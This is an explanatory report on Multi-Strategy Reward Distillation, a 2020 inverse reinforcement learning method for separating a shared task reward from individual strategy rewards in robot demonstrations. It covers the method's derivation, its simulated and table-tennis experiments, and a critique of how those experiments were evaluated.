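# Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation: Letian Chen and coauthors' 2020 method for learning one goal from people who pursue it differently

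## Inferring a goal from people who pursue it in different ways

Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (MSRD) is a method for inferring people's goal from recordings of them doing the same task in different ways. Letian Chen, Rohan Paleja, Muyleng Ghuy and Matthew Gombolay, all of the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta, published it in the proceedings of the 2020 ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction. Their field is learning from demonstration, in which people teach a robot a task by showing it how instead of programming it.

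Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) use tennis to illustrate the problem in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*. Every player wants to win, but one follows the serve to the net while another stays back and counter-punches, depending on their own skills and their opponent's. An algorithm that fits one objective to both players' matches will tend to confuse the goal of winning with one player's style.

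A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions in which someone performs the task. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function scores states and actions, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize the total score, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from demonstrations and infers a reward function that would account for them. Ng and Russell derived three early algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

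Imitation learning copies demonstrators by fitting a policy directly to their recorded states and actions. Such policies tend to be fragile, because a small error can take the robot into a state that no demonstrator visited, where the policy has no data to guide it. A change in how the environment responds can do the same. A reward function should hold up better under such changes, since it describes the goal of the behavior. Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014) point out in *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the environment in table tennis changes with every new opponent, so blindly following an expert's strategy will not win matches.

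### Reward ambiguity and the maximum-entropy assumption

Many different reward functions explain the same demonstrations equally well, a problem that researchers call reward ambiguity. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, so it fits any demonstrations but is never useful. Observing more behavior does not remove the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, starts from the observation that even perfect information about optimal behavior leaves the reward undetermined.

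A less obvious source of ambiguity is reward shaping, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put at the center of their work. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount per time step. When the discounted extra terms are added up along a path, nearly everything cancels, because the γΦ(s′) from each step offsets the −Φ(s′) from the next. Over a long run, what remains depends only on the starting state, which no action can change. The best policy is therefore the same under r and r′, although the two functions may look very different. If the environment changes, the best policies can differ, because a learned reward that depends on state and action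 can have the old environment's transitions built into its extra term. Once actions lead to different states, the terms no longer cancel.

So IRL needs some further assumption to choose among the candidates. Maximum-margin methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations beat every alternative by a margin. MSRD rests instead on the maximum-entropy assumption, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues set out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2008. It holds that the probability of a demonstration τ grows exponentially with its total reward:

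p(τ) ∝ exp(Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ))

A path whose total reward is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose total is 3 higher is about 20 times as probable. (If the environment is random, the formula also needs a factor for the probability of each transition.) The algorithm then selects the reward that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. The model allows for human error, since worse paths are less likely but still possible. It also rules out a reward of zero everywhere in most cases, because that would make the observed paths no more probable than any others.

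*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this kind of inference with a closely related model and a five-by-five grid that contains puddles. One recorded path leads from start to goal and stays dry. This path is more probable if puddles carry a lower reward than dry ground, so the algorithm infers that the traveler was avoiding them, though the traveler might just have taken one of the many shortest paths. Under the inferred reward, the path has a probability of about 0.17.

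*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes maximum causal entropy, a version of the assumption adapted to random environments, as the most popular formulation of IRL. It does not remove the ambiguity created by reward shaping, however. Fu and colleagues note that maximum entropy determines which of many optimal policies explains the demonstrations, but not which of many rewards explains that policy.

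### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Finding the most probable reward runs into a practical obstacle. Turning the exponential into a probability means dividing by a sum over all possible paths, and a robot has far too many of those, and often no exact model of its surroundings. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues on which MSRD builds, gets around the sum by training two components against each other. One is a policy, which generates behavior. The other is a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a given state and action came from a demonstration and not from the policy. In AIRL's simplest version the discriminator has this form:

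D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

The term π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to action a in state s, which the algorithm can look up. Training the discriminator therefore changes only f, a neural network that serves as the learned reward. Suppose the policy takes some action with probability 0.2 and exp(f) is 0.6. Then D is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75, so the action looks more like a demonstrator's than the policy's. Training repeats the following steps.

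1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions that result.
2. Adjust f so that the discriminator better separates these records from the demonstrations, by minimizing −E[log D] over the demonstrations minus E[log(1 − D)] over the policy's own records. This tends to raise f on what demonstrators do and lower it on what only the policy does.
3. Give each of the policy's actions the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s), and improve the policy on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.
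4. Start again with the improved policy.

(The MSRD paper's summary of AIRL prints the last term of step 2 as 1 − log D. This is a misprint, and the paper's later formulas have it right.)

In the numerical example, the action earns log 3, about 1.1, so the policy will take it more often. The −log π term rewards entropy by favoring a policy that keeps its actions varied. At the ideal end point, the policy's behavior is indistinguishable from the demonstrators', so D equals 1/2 everywhere.

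When D is 1/2, exp(f) equals the demonstrators' action probability. Fu and colleagues identify f in this case as the advantage function, which scores how much better each action is than the overall value of the state in which it occurs. This is a valid reward, but it is tied to the environment of the demonstrations. They therefore built a second version, which splits f into a reward that can depend on the state alone and a separate term, γh(s′) − h(s), that absorbs the shaping.

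To test it, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, disabled and shrank two of its legs, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The state-only version scored 130.3. A policy transferred directly from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a similar method that copies behavior without recovering a reward, scored −58.8, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. AIRL and GAIL did about equally well when the environment stayed the same, so the benefit of learning a reward appeared when the environment changed, and it depended on the second version of f. Chen and colleagues cite this robustness as a reason to prefer IRL, but the formulas in their paper use the simple discriminator, for which Fu and colleagues offer no such guarantee.

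### What goes wrong when demonstrators differ

AIRL also assumes that a single reward explains all the demonstrations. Chen's master's thesis, *Robot Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (2020), which includes the MSRD work, uses a small grid to show the consequences of this assumption. A robot has to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. One demonstrator goes right and then down, another goes down and then right, and both routes are equally fast.

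The result of fitting one policy to both routes depends on the kind of policy. A table of probabilities could choose a direction at random in the first cell and follow either route from there, which does no harm. But robots mostly move in continuous space, and a typical neural-network policy has a single preferred action in each state, with some spread around it. Such a policy may average "right" and "down" into a diagonal through the middle, where nobody went. Or it may follow only one route, which is the behavior Chen attributes to AIRL. That may be tolerable in a policy, since the robot still arrives, but it is more serious in a reward, because a function that scores one route highly and the other poorly mixes somebody's preference into the goal.

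Collecting more data, the usual remedy for reward ambiguity, can make this worse, because more demonstrators bring more ways of doing the task. Chen attributes this variety to the difficulty of the tasks. People cannot compute the best solution to a complicated control problem, so they rely on rules of thumb, which vary from person to person.

Demonstrators may differ in strategy or in skill, and the two call for different treatment. People with different strategies, like the two in the grid, do about equally well by different means. When skill differs, as between a beginner and an expert at tennis, a learner would want to know whose example to trust. MSRD deals with differences in strategy and assumes that every demonstration comes close to the best possible performance of the shared task. The thesis addresses unequal skill with separate algorithms. Chen also lists differences of environment,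 robot body and task, but leaves them to future work.

The problem had already appeared in flight-simulator research by the early 1990s. In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues logged people's control actions and used the logs to build autopilots. According to Bain and Sammut's *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (2001), three people each flew the same seven-stage plan 30 times, from take-off through two turns to landing, which yielded about 90,000 recorded events. Because each pilot could fly even this strict plan differently, the researchers built a separate autopilot from each pilot's logs. One pilot might hold a steady altitude by adjusting the throttle, for instance, while another might constantly correct with the elevators, which pitch the aircraft up and down.

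Chen and colleagues cite this finding as a motivation for MSRD, although their reference number points to a different work. Chen's thesis cites the right one. They also state the finding more strongly, as a case for learning from a single trajectory and disregarding the rest, whereas Bain and Sammut describe sorting the data by pilot. Bain and Sammut call the throttle the preferred way to hold altitude, so even in this example the pilots' strategies differ partly in skill. The assumption that all demonstrators are nearly optimal may therefore be harder to satisfy than it seems from the grid example.

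### Answers before 2020

One response is to sort the demonstrations first. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues gave the example of a driver who heads carefully to the store one day and rushes to a meeting on another. If the driver labels each trip with its purpose, the problem splits into separate IRL problems. Without labels, their algorithm alternates between computing the probability that each trip belongs to each cluster, given the cluster's current reward, and rerunning IRL for every cluster with the trips weighted by those probabilities. In 2014 work on robots that collaborate with people, Nikolaidis and colleagues likewise clustered behaviors and ran IRL on each cluster. Islam (2026) continues the approach in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*.

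Clustering suits people who have different goals, but tennis players share the goal of winning. Clustering them gives each group a separate reward without identifying winning as the part those rewards have in common. Chen and colleagues raise the same objection to OptionGAN, a 2018 method that divides the demonstrated states into regions and learns a separate reward and policy for each. Dividing by state also seems a poor fit for the grid, where both demonstrators start in the same cell but act differently there.

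InfoGAIL and a similar extension of GAIL, both from 2017, add a hidden variable that represents the style of a demonstration, so the learned policy can reproduce several styles without averaging them. But the policy is still fragile because it copies behavior, and it doesn't state the goal in a form that someone could reuse in a changed environment.

Repeated IRL, which Amin, Jiang and Singh proposed in 2017, is closer to MSRD in form because it adds a task reward and a personal preference together. But it uses the opposite kind of data, observing one person performing many tasks to infer the preference that persists across them. Chen and colleagues object that it assumes the reward for every task, and its weight relative to the preference, are already known. A 2018 variant learns the weight but still needs the task reward, so both methods are little help in finding out what the goal is.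 Both also work only with finite sets of states and actions, which rules out most robot control.

Before Chen and coauthors chose table tennis for their robot, Muelling and colleagues had studied strategy in the sport. They recorded skilled and inexperienced players with a motion-capture system and modeled the reward as a weighted sum of hand-picked features, mainly the positions of the ball and the players; they left out spin. To find the weights, they compared an expert's play with that of less skilled players, assuming that the expert's choices were better. The resulting reward captured enough to distinguish the expert from players of other skill levels and styles. By design, though, it combines the goal of the game and the strategic information in one function, so nobody can tell from it which part of the expert's play served the goal and which was personal style. MSRD learns the two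 as separate functions at the same time, provided that someone has labeled each demonstration with its strategy.

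## How the method separates the task reward from the strategy rewards

MSRD assumes that people perform one task using N different strategies. Each demonstration has a label from 1 to N that identifies the strategy rather than the person giving it. An expert who has mastered several strategies can demonstrate all of them, and in the table tennis experiment every participant demonstrated the same three strokes.

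Chen and colleagues assume that demonstrators are nearly optimal and that they value success at the task above sticking to a particular strategy. If so, demonstrations of several strategies provide more information about the task than demonstrations of one, because a habit that appears in only some strategies is unlikely to be part of the goal.

(The paper expands the abbreviation MSRD in two ways, as "Multi-Style" in its introduction and as "Multi-Strategy" in the title of its algorithm. Chen's thesis uses "Multi-Strategy".)

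### A shared reward plus a remainder

The method represents the reward behind strategy i as a sum:

R(i) = R(0) + αᵢ S(i)

MSRD assumes that a demonstrator using strategy i maximizes the strategy-combined reward, R(i) = R(0) + αᵢS(i). R(0) is the task reward, which all strategies share, S(i) is the strategy-only reward, and αᵢ is a positive weight. R(0) and each S(i) have separate neural networks, so three strategies require four networks.

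Chen and colleagues defend the linear form mainly by citing precedent. Repeated IRL also adds a task reward to a preference. Reinforcement learning researchers often add a bonus for curiosity or entropy to a task's reward, and many hand-designed rewards are sums. For example, the standard reward for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, combines forward speed, a bonus for staying alive and a penalty on actions. A sum is also easy to interpret because researchers can plot its parts separately.

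These precedents show that adding rewards is convenient, not that human preferences combine this way. But the assumption is weaker than it looks, because S(i) can be any function that its network can represent. For any R(0) and R(i), setting S(i) to (R(i) − R(0))/αᵢ makes the equation true. If a player likes topspin only when the ball comes in high, S(i) can reward that combination. Repeated IRL makes a stronger assumption, because the same preference has to fit many tasks. In MSRD the strategy-only reward is whatever remains after subtracting the task reward, so it depends on which R(0) training produces.

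### From separate networks to two columns

Distillation means training one network to take over what others have learned. Chen and colleagues first consider a version in which every strategy-combined reward R(i) has a network of its own and a further network, R(0), distills what they share. Training maximizes the following sum over all strategies:

Σᵢ { E[log Dᵢ] over demonstrations of strategy i + E[log(1 − Dᵢ)] over the records of policy π(i) − E[ |R(i) − R(0)| ] }

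The first two terms are AIRL's objective with the sign reversed, since training now maximizes it. Dᵢ is AIRL's discriminator with R(i) in place of f. The last term penalizes each strategy's reward for differing from the common one, which expresses the assumption that everyone cares most about the task. Earlier distillation work mostly dealt with classifiers and could compare their outputs using KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Rewards are ordinary numbers, not probabilities, so Chen and colleagues use the distance between them instead.

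The original definition of the penalty averages over the states and actions that the best policy for R(i) would visit. Finding that policy would take a full run of reinforcement learning after every change to the reward. MSRD therefore alternates between small improvements to the reward and to the policy, as AIRL does.

This version should work in principle, but Chen and colleagues expect it to be slow. R(0) appears only in the penalty, so it can improve only by copying the other networks. At the start R(0) contains nothing useful, but the penalty already pulls every R(i) toward it. Suppose R(0) is close to zero everywhere and a discriminator is pushing R(i) up to 3 for an action that demonstrators favor. The penalty resists that change until R(0) catches up, which it can do only after R(i) has moved.

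Chen and colleagues took their solution from *Distral*, in which Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017) addressed a related problem. They had several tasks with known rewards and wanted a single policy that captured what the solutions had in common. They trained a policy for each task and penalized its KL divergence from the shared policy. In the two-column version, the policy for task i has this form:

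πᵢ(a|s) ∝ exp(α h(s, a) + β fᵢ(s, a))

The network h serves all the tasks, and fᵢ adjusts it for task i. Whatever h already contains is immediately available to every task, so fᵢ only has to supply a correction. (The MSRD paper summarizes this as adding one policy to another, but the addition takes place inside the exponential.)

MSRD's linear model gives it the same structure. Since R(i) − R(0) equals αᵢ S(i), substituting one for the other in the first objective gives the version that MSRD uses:

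Σᵢ { E[log Dᵢ] + E[log(1 − Dᵢ)] − αᵢ E[ |S(i)| ] }, with R(0) + αᵢ S(i) in the place of f in Dᵢ

The task reward, R(0), is now part of every discriminator. If a higher score for some action would help all of them, they all push R(0) in the same direction. If it would help some and hurt others, their effects on R(0) tend to cancel out, and the strategy-only rewards, S(i), account for the differences. The penalty applies only to the size of S(i), which discourages putting anything there that R(0) could represent.

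Distral's results suggest that the two-column form helps most when the problems have a lot in common. The two-column versions learned faster than the single-column ones on eight mazes, but the single-column versions did better, especially early on, on eight laser-tag games that differed much more from one another. Teh and colleagues warn that sharing behavior too quickly might prevent effective exploration of individual tasks. Strategies for one task should have more in common than different games do, so the idea seems a good fit for MSRD. However, Chen and colleagues compare MSRD with AIRL and not with the slower version, so they do not measure how much the two columns contribute.

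### What the weights do

Chen and colleagues interpret αᵢ as the influence of the strategy-only reward. A larger αᵢ gives S(i) more influence, they argue, and also a heavier penalty, so that it does not overwhelm the task reward. But the two effects cancel out. Doubling αᵢ and halving S(i) leaves both the combined reward and the penalty unchanged. The weight may affect how training proceeds, but if the networks are flexible enough it does not affect where the best solution lies. (If the penalty used the square of S(i), a larger αᵢ would actually make the same contribution cheaper.)

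The balance depends instead on the weight of the whole penalty relative to the discriminator terms. In the 2020 formula, this weight is effectively 1. *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) describes FLAIR, a successor that needs no labels, and compares it with MSRD. For both methods, the paper lists a weight of 0.01 on the strategy-only reward and a further penalty on the task reward, with a weight of 0.0001.

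At a state and action that the demonstrations and the policy visit equally often, AIRL would settle at D = 1/2. With a penalty of weight w, a positive strategy-only reward can settle only at D = (1 − w)/2. For w = 0.01 this is 0.495, a negligible change. For w = 1, D would have to be zero, which no finite reward can produce, so the strategy-only reward would be zero at that point. A small weight therefore seems necessary for the method to reproduce strategies accurately.

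### The algorithm step by step

1. Collect the demonstrations and sort them by strategy label.
2. Create the networks for the task reward, the strategy-only rewards and one policy per strategy.
3. Fix the weights αᵢ.
4. Take the first strategy and run its policy to record K trajectories, where K is at most the number of demonstrations of that strategy.
5. Draw K demonstrations of the same strategy at random.
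6. Use both sets to update R(0) and S(i) on the two-column objective.
7. Score every step of the policy's trajectories with the updated combined reward R(i).
8. Improve the policy on those scores, plus an entropy bonus, with trust region policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update.
9. Repeat steps 4 to 8 for each of the other strategies, then start again with the first, until training converges.
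10. Return the task reward, the strategy rewards and the policies.

Step 7 differs slightly from AIRL, where the policy's reward is f − log π. Here the entropy bonus in step 8 replaces the − log π term.

The method updates the task reward, R(0), on one strategy at a time, so R(0) could drift toward whichever strategy came last. Chen and colleagues suggest applying the changes to R(0) only after going through every strategy, which would make its training more stable.

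### What determines the split

Neither the paper nor the thesis examines whether the demonstrations determine how a combined reward divides into its two parts. The argument and example below are this report's own and follow from the authors' objective.

Adding any function g to the task reward and subtracting g/αᵢ from every strategy-only reward leaves each combined reward unchanged, along with the discriminators and the policies. The demonstrations therefore cannot show which split between task and strategy rewards is right, and more demonstrations of the same strategies would not help. This ambiguity adds to the reward ambiguity already in each R(i). Only the penalty, the limits of the networks and the path of training can determine the split.

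The choice of penalty matters even in a very small example. A pendulum is mounted on a cart, and the true task reward is minus the size of its angle in degrees. The example covers only −10°, 0° and +10°. Demonstrator A likes leaning left, which adds 4 to the reward at −10°. B likes leaning right, which adds 4 at +10°. C has no preference. Each follows a separate strategy, and every αᵢ is 1. The example assumes that training has already found the correct combined rewards and that all three policies visit the three angles equally often.

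| | −10° | 0° | +10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| True task reward | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| A's combined reward | −6 | 0 | −10 |
| B's combined reward | −10 | 0 | −6 |
| C's combined reward | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Task reward with an absolute-value penalty | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Task reward with a squared penalty | −8.67 | 0 | −8.67 |

At −10°, the absolute-value penalty is smallest at the number with the smallest total distance from −6, −10 and −10. That total is 4 for −10, 6 for −8 and 8 for −6. The median always minimizes the total distance, and here it is the true task reward. A squared penalty is smallest at the mean, −8.67. This gives B and C a strategy-only reward of −1.33 at −10°, as if they disliked leaning left, although neither does.

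The paper's formula takes the norm of a single number without squaring it, which gives an absolute value. But Chen and colleagues call the term "L2-regularization", which usually means a squared penalty, so their software may have behaved more like the last row of the table.

The median works in this example because most strategies agree with the true reward at each angle. With only A and B, every value between −10 and −6 has the same total penalty at −10°, so the absolute-value penalty doesn't determine how to split the reward. The hopper experiment also has only two strategies. With a single strategy, the penalty is lowest when the task reward equals that strategy's whole reward. Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay (2022), in *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, adapt MSRD to demonstrations that arrive one at a time. They postpone its training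 until there are two strategies, to avoid biasing the task reward. In FLAIR's experiments, this training starts once there are three strategies.

If all three demonstrators add 4 at −10°, the task reward there is −6 under both penalties. The shared habit becomes part of the learned task reward, and nothing in the demonstrations could correct this. Under the absolute-value penalty, this happens even if only two of the three share the habit. Jayanthi and colleagues warn of a similar limitation in their own method, where the task reward may be biased if the first demonstrations are not diverse enough.

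The example is also optimistic in assuming equal visits. The penalty averages over the states that each strategy's policy visits, and a policy that favors leaning left will spend more time there. Suppose A accounts for 80% of the visits to −10°, and B and C for 10% each. A task reward of −10 at that angle now gives a penalty of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, while −6 gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The weighted median is −6, so A's preference ends up in the task reward.

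If B dominates the visits to +10° in the same way, the learned task reward is (−6, 0, −6). Upright is still the best position, and the values are exactly proportional to the true ones, so the correlation coefficient that Chen and colleagues use to judge rewards in simulation would not reveal the error. But adding a penalty for effort to this task reward could produce a policy that allows more leaning than the true reward would justify.

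In the extreme case, where only one strategy visits a state, the task reward can absorb that strategy's entire reward there without penalty. This would happen along most of the two routes through the grid in Chen's thesis, which meet only at the start and the finish. The absorption does little harm in that example because both routes are equally good. But it suggests that MSRD generally needs strategies that visit some of the same states and differ in what they prefer there.

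Holding the combined rewards fixed simplifies the arithmetic but is not necessary for the result. The task reward is a weighted median of the combined rewards at any optimum of the full two-column objective, provided the networks can set every value independently.

### A reward or an advantage

The example also took for granted that AIRL recovers each combined reward. With the simple discriminator in the MSRD paper, it recovers the advantage of each action instead, as Fu and colleagues found. In their setting the advantage equals the logarithm of the action's probability, so for MSRD the ideal end point, leaving aside the effect of the penalty, would be:

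R(0)(s, a) + αᵢ S(i)(s, a) = log π(i)(a|s)

The task reward would then be a weighted median of these logarithms. It would show which actions the strategies share, but not whether one state is better than another. A policy that chooses left and right with equal probability gives each action a score of log 0.5, about −0.69, whether the pendulum is upright or almost on its side.

Fu and colleagues showed the consequences in randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions, where the only reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. A learned reward that depended only on the state matched the true one, but a learned reward that could also depend on the action became an advantage function instead. After they changed the transitions between states, the state-only reward still led to optimal behavior, while the other led to behavior only marginally better than random. Taken literally,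 the formulas in the MSRD paper would have the same weakness.

The software probably did something else. Chen and colleagues plot the learned task reward for the pendulum against its angle alone and find a peak near upright. An advantage function would give no reason to expect that peak. Jayanthi and colleagues write MSRD's objective with AIRL's second discriminator and a state-only reward. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues also make the rewards depend only on the state. Both papers share authors with the original, so the 2020 experiments may well have used this version too.

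In that case a stronger result applies. Fu and colleagues prove that AIRL can recover the true reward up to a constant if actions have predictable effects, the transitions link the states in a suitable way and the true reward depends only on the state. For MSRD, people's preferences must also depend only on the state, which excludes preferences about the actions themselves. For example, if pilots hold the same altitude with different controls, a state-only reward might not distinguish them unless the recorded state includes the positions of those controls.

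## The 2020 experiments in simulation and on a table tennis robot

Checking whether MSRD has separated a goal from a style requires knowing the true goal and style, and people can rarely describe their own preferences that precisely. Chen and colleagues therefore ran their main tests on simulated demonstrators whose rewards they had written themselves. Afterwards they had people teach a robot to play table tennis.

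Chen and colleagues used two standard simulations, the inverted pendulum and the hopper. The inverted pendulum is the one in the three-angle example above, with the same task reward, and its cart moves left or right to keep the pole upright. The hopper is a harder task, using a robot with three joints and 11 numbers describing its state. Its reward in these experiments is its forward speed. Both simulations normally end an attempt when the pole or the robot falls. Chen and colleagues removed that rule and stopped each attempt after 1,000 steps instead, which allowed unusual ways of moving, such as crawling.

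### Manufacturing different demonstrators

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to find a single way of maximizing a reward. To get several, the researchers added a diversity bonus to the task reward and trained the demonstrators on the sum.

One of their two bonuses came from DIAYN, a method that Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Diversity is All You Need*. DIAYN trains a classifier to guess, from the current state, which of several policies is acting. The policy then earns this bonus:

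log q(z|s) − log p(z)

Here q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct policy, z, and p is the probability of guessing it at random. With 20 policies, p is 0.05. A state in which the classifier is 90% sure of the right policy gives a reward of log 18, or about 2.9, while a state in which it can only guess gives zero. The policies therefore come to visit different states, where the classifier can tell them apart.

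The original DIAYN uses no task reward, but Eysenbach and colleagues found that it still learned several distinct ways to balance the inverted pendulum, and that the hopper learned to balance, dive, and hop forward and backward. Chen and colleagues needed every demonstrator to attempt the same task, so they kept the task reward and added DIAYN's bonus to it.

Their second bonus rewards a strategy for being in states where its policy chooses different actions from the others. For strategy k in state s, it is the sum of the KL divergences between that strategy's action probabilities and those of each other strategy:

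Σᵢ KL(πₖ(·|s) ‖ πᵢ(·|s))

Suppose one policy pushes the cart with an average force of +1 and another with an average force of −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The KL divergence between them is then 2. Eysenbach and colleagues had ignored actions because an observer can't see an action that doesn't affect the environment, such as how hard a robot grips a cup that stays still.

Chen and colleagues picked 20 of the resulting policies for the pendulum and two for the hopper. Most of the pendulum strategies hold the pole at different angles, though some keep it up by rocking the cart back and forth. The hopper hops in one strategy and crawls in the other. Holding the pole at an angle necessarily loses some task reward, so the demonstrators that do this are only roughly optimal.

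The simulated demonstrators fit MSRD's model by construction, since each maximizes a task reward plus a weighted bonus. The linear form alone gives MSRD little advantage, because the strategy-only rewards are so flexible. The DIAYN bonus also helps by ruling out habits that all the demonstrators share, which MSRD would treat as part of the goal. It rules them out because the classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so no state can earn a high bonus for every strategy at once. People often do share habits; most tennis players are right-handed, for example.

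The KL bonus may have the opposite effect. If there are only two strategies and their policies vary by the same amount, the divergence is equal in both directions, so both strategies earn the same bonus in every state. A preference they fully share would belong in MSRD's task reward. Chen's thesis does not specify which bonus produced the hopping and crawling strategies.

### How well MSRD recovered the task reward

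The researchers tested the learned task rewards on trajectories of varying quality, produced by adding noise to the policies of the different strategies. They measured the correlation between the trajectories' learned and true rewards. For this comparison, they trained AIRL on all the demonstrations together to learn a single reward. For the strategy rewards, they trained it on each strategy separately.

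| Correlation with the ground-truth reward | MSRD | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, task reward | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Hopper, task reward | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Pendulum, strategy reward (mean of 20) | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| Hopper, hopping reward | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Hopper, crawling reward | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. On the pendulum, this share is over 99% for MSRD and 26% for AIRL. On the hopper, it is 89% for MSRD and 79% for AIRL, a much smaller gap. Chen and colleagues attribute AIRL's low score on the pendulum to a reward that overfits some strategies and is unreliable for the others. That would fit with a larger gap on the pendulum, which had 20 strategies, than on the hopper, which had two, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

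The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because MSRD also received the strategy labels and trained 20 policies for the pendulum, while AIRL had no labels and had to imitate all 20 strategies with a single policy. Chen and colleagues compared MSRD only with AIRL because MSRD builds on it, and they considered this the fairest comparison. They could also have used the labels to train AIRL on each strategy separately and averaged the resulting rewards, but they didn't try this, although they had already trained the separate rewards for their other test. In the three-angle example above, the average of the combined rewards is (−8.67, 0, −8.67), which correlates perfectly with the true task reward. Averaging might work less well in practice, because separately learned rewards can have different scales and each is reliable only where its own policy has been.

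The way Chen and coauthors rescaled the rewards also limits what the high correlations can show. They rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 within each strategy, reasoning that shifting or scaling a reward does not change what it encourages. This is true if the same change applies everywhere, but rescaling each strategy separately removes differences in reward between strategies. Suppose the hopper's hopping trajectories truly earn between 300 and 400 and its crawling trajectories between 100 and 200, but a learned reward swaps the two ranges. After rescaling, the correlation could still be perfect, yet a new policy trained on that learned reward would learn to crawl.

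The researchers rescaled AIRL's rewards in the same way, so the rescaling probably does not explain MSRD's lead. Because of it, however, the 0.998 figure measures how well the task reward ranks good and bad performances of the same strategy, not whether it can compare one strategy with another. That comparison is important for a method that is supposed to remove style from the goal.

Correlations of this kind also depend on the choice of trajectories, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) showed in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They learned a reward for steering a point through a maze and compared it with the true one. The distances they reported convert to a correlation of 0.999 on the trajectories of a policy that moved at random, but only 0.74 on those of an expert. They recommend testing on a broad range of plausible behavior, and the noisy trajectories in the MSRD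 experiments come close to that. But a high correlation is easier to get when some of the trajectories are terrible than when all of them are good.

The measure can also make a reward look worse than it is. In another of Gleave and colleagues' tests, two rewards that differed only by reward shaping, and so encouraged the same behavior, had a correlation of about 0.37. The starting position varied between trajectories, so shaping added different amounts to their totals. AIRL's correlation of 0.51 on the pendulum therefore does not prove that its reward would have led to bad behavior.

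A more direct test would be to train a new policy on the learned task reward alone. Gleave and colleagues did this with AIRL in the maze. The policy that AIRL trained alongside its state-only reward scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. But when they trained a new policy on the finished AIRL reward in the same maze, it scored −27.3. They suggest that the reward was reasonable along the paths AIRL's own policy took but not on the different paths a new policy tries while learning.

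MSRD trains its rewards and policies together in the same way, so it could have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues did not train a new policy on the task reward in either the original simulations or altered ones. The 2020 experiments therefore do not test their argument that a learned reward still works when the environment changes.

### How well MSRD recovered the strategies

The ground truth for each strategy reward was the diversity bonus that the demonstrator had received. Over the 20 pendulum strategies, the mean correlation with this bonus was 0.779 for MSRD and 0.635 for AIRL, though the correlations varied considerably between strategies (standard deviations of 0.239 and 0.324).

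A paired t-test gave t(19) = 1.813 and a one-tailed p-value of 0.0428, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-tailed test counts only differences in the predicted direction, and Chen and colleagues had predicted that MSRD would do better. The more common two-tailed test would give about 0.086, which is not significant. From the reported figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −0.02 to 0.31. This interval may be too narrow, because the test assumes that the 20 differences are independent, but MSRD learned all its strategy-only rewards jointly with one task reward.

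The larger problem is that the two methods were estimating different things. When AIRL learns from a single strategy, its reward should contain both the task and the style, but the researchers compared it with the style alone. If AIRL recovered the combined reward perfectly, and the task and style parts varied equally and independently, its correlation with the style part would be only 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the task part had twice the standard deviation of the style part, the correlation would be 0.45. AIRL's average of 0.635 is therefore compatible with learning the combined reward very well.

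The comparison does show that MSRD, unlike AIRL, estimates style separately. To test whether this estimate is good, the researchers could have subtracted the average of the 20 AIRL rewards from each one and used the remainders as the baseline.

Another test avoids this problem because it doesn't involve AIRL. Chen and colleagues used each of the 20 strategy-only rewards to score trajectories from all 20 strategies, and 16 of the rewards scored their own strategy's trajectories highest. Guessing would get about one right, so the strategy-only rewards clearly contain information about style. However, a reward that still included the task might also pass this test, since it too would favor the behavior it was trained on.

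The researchers also plotted some of the pendulum rewards against the pole's angle, holding the cart's position and both velocities at zero. The reward for strategy 13 favors leaning left and the one for strategy 4 favors leaning right, which matches what those demonstrators did. The task reward was larger in magnitude than the strategy-only rewards, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the method emphasizes the task. But the penalty in MSRD's objective would tend to keep the strategy-only rewards small anyway.

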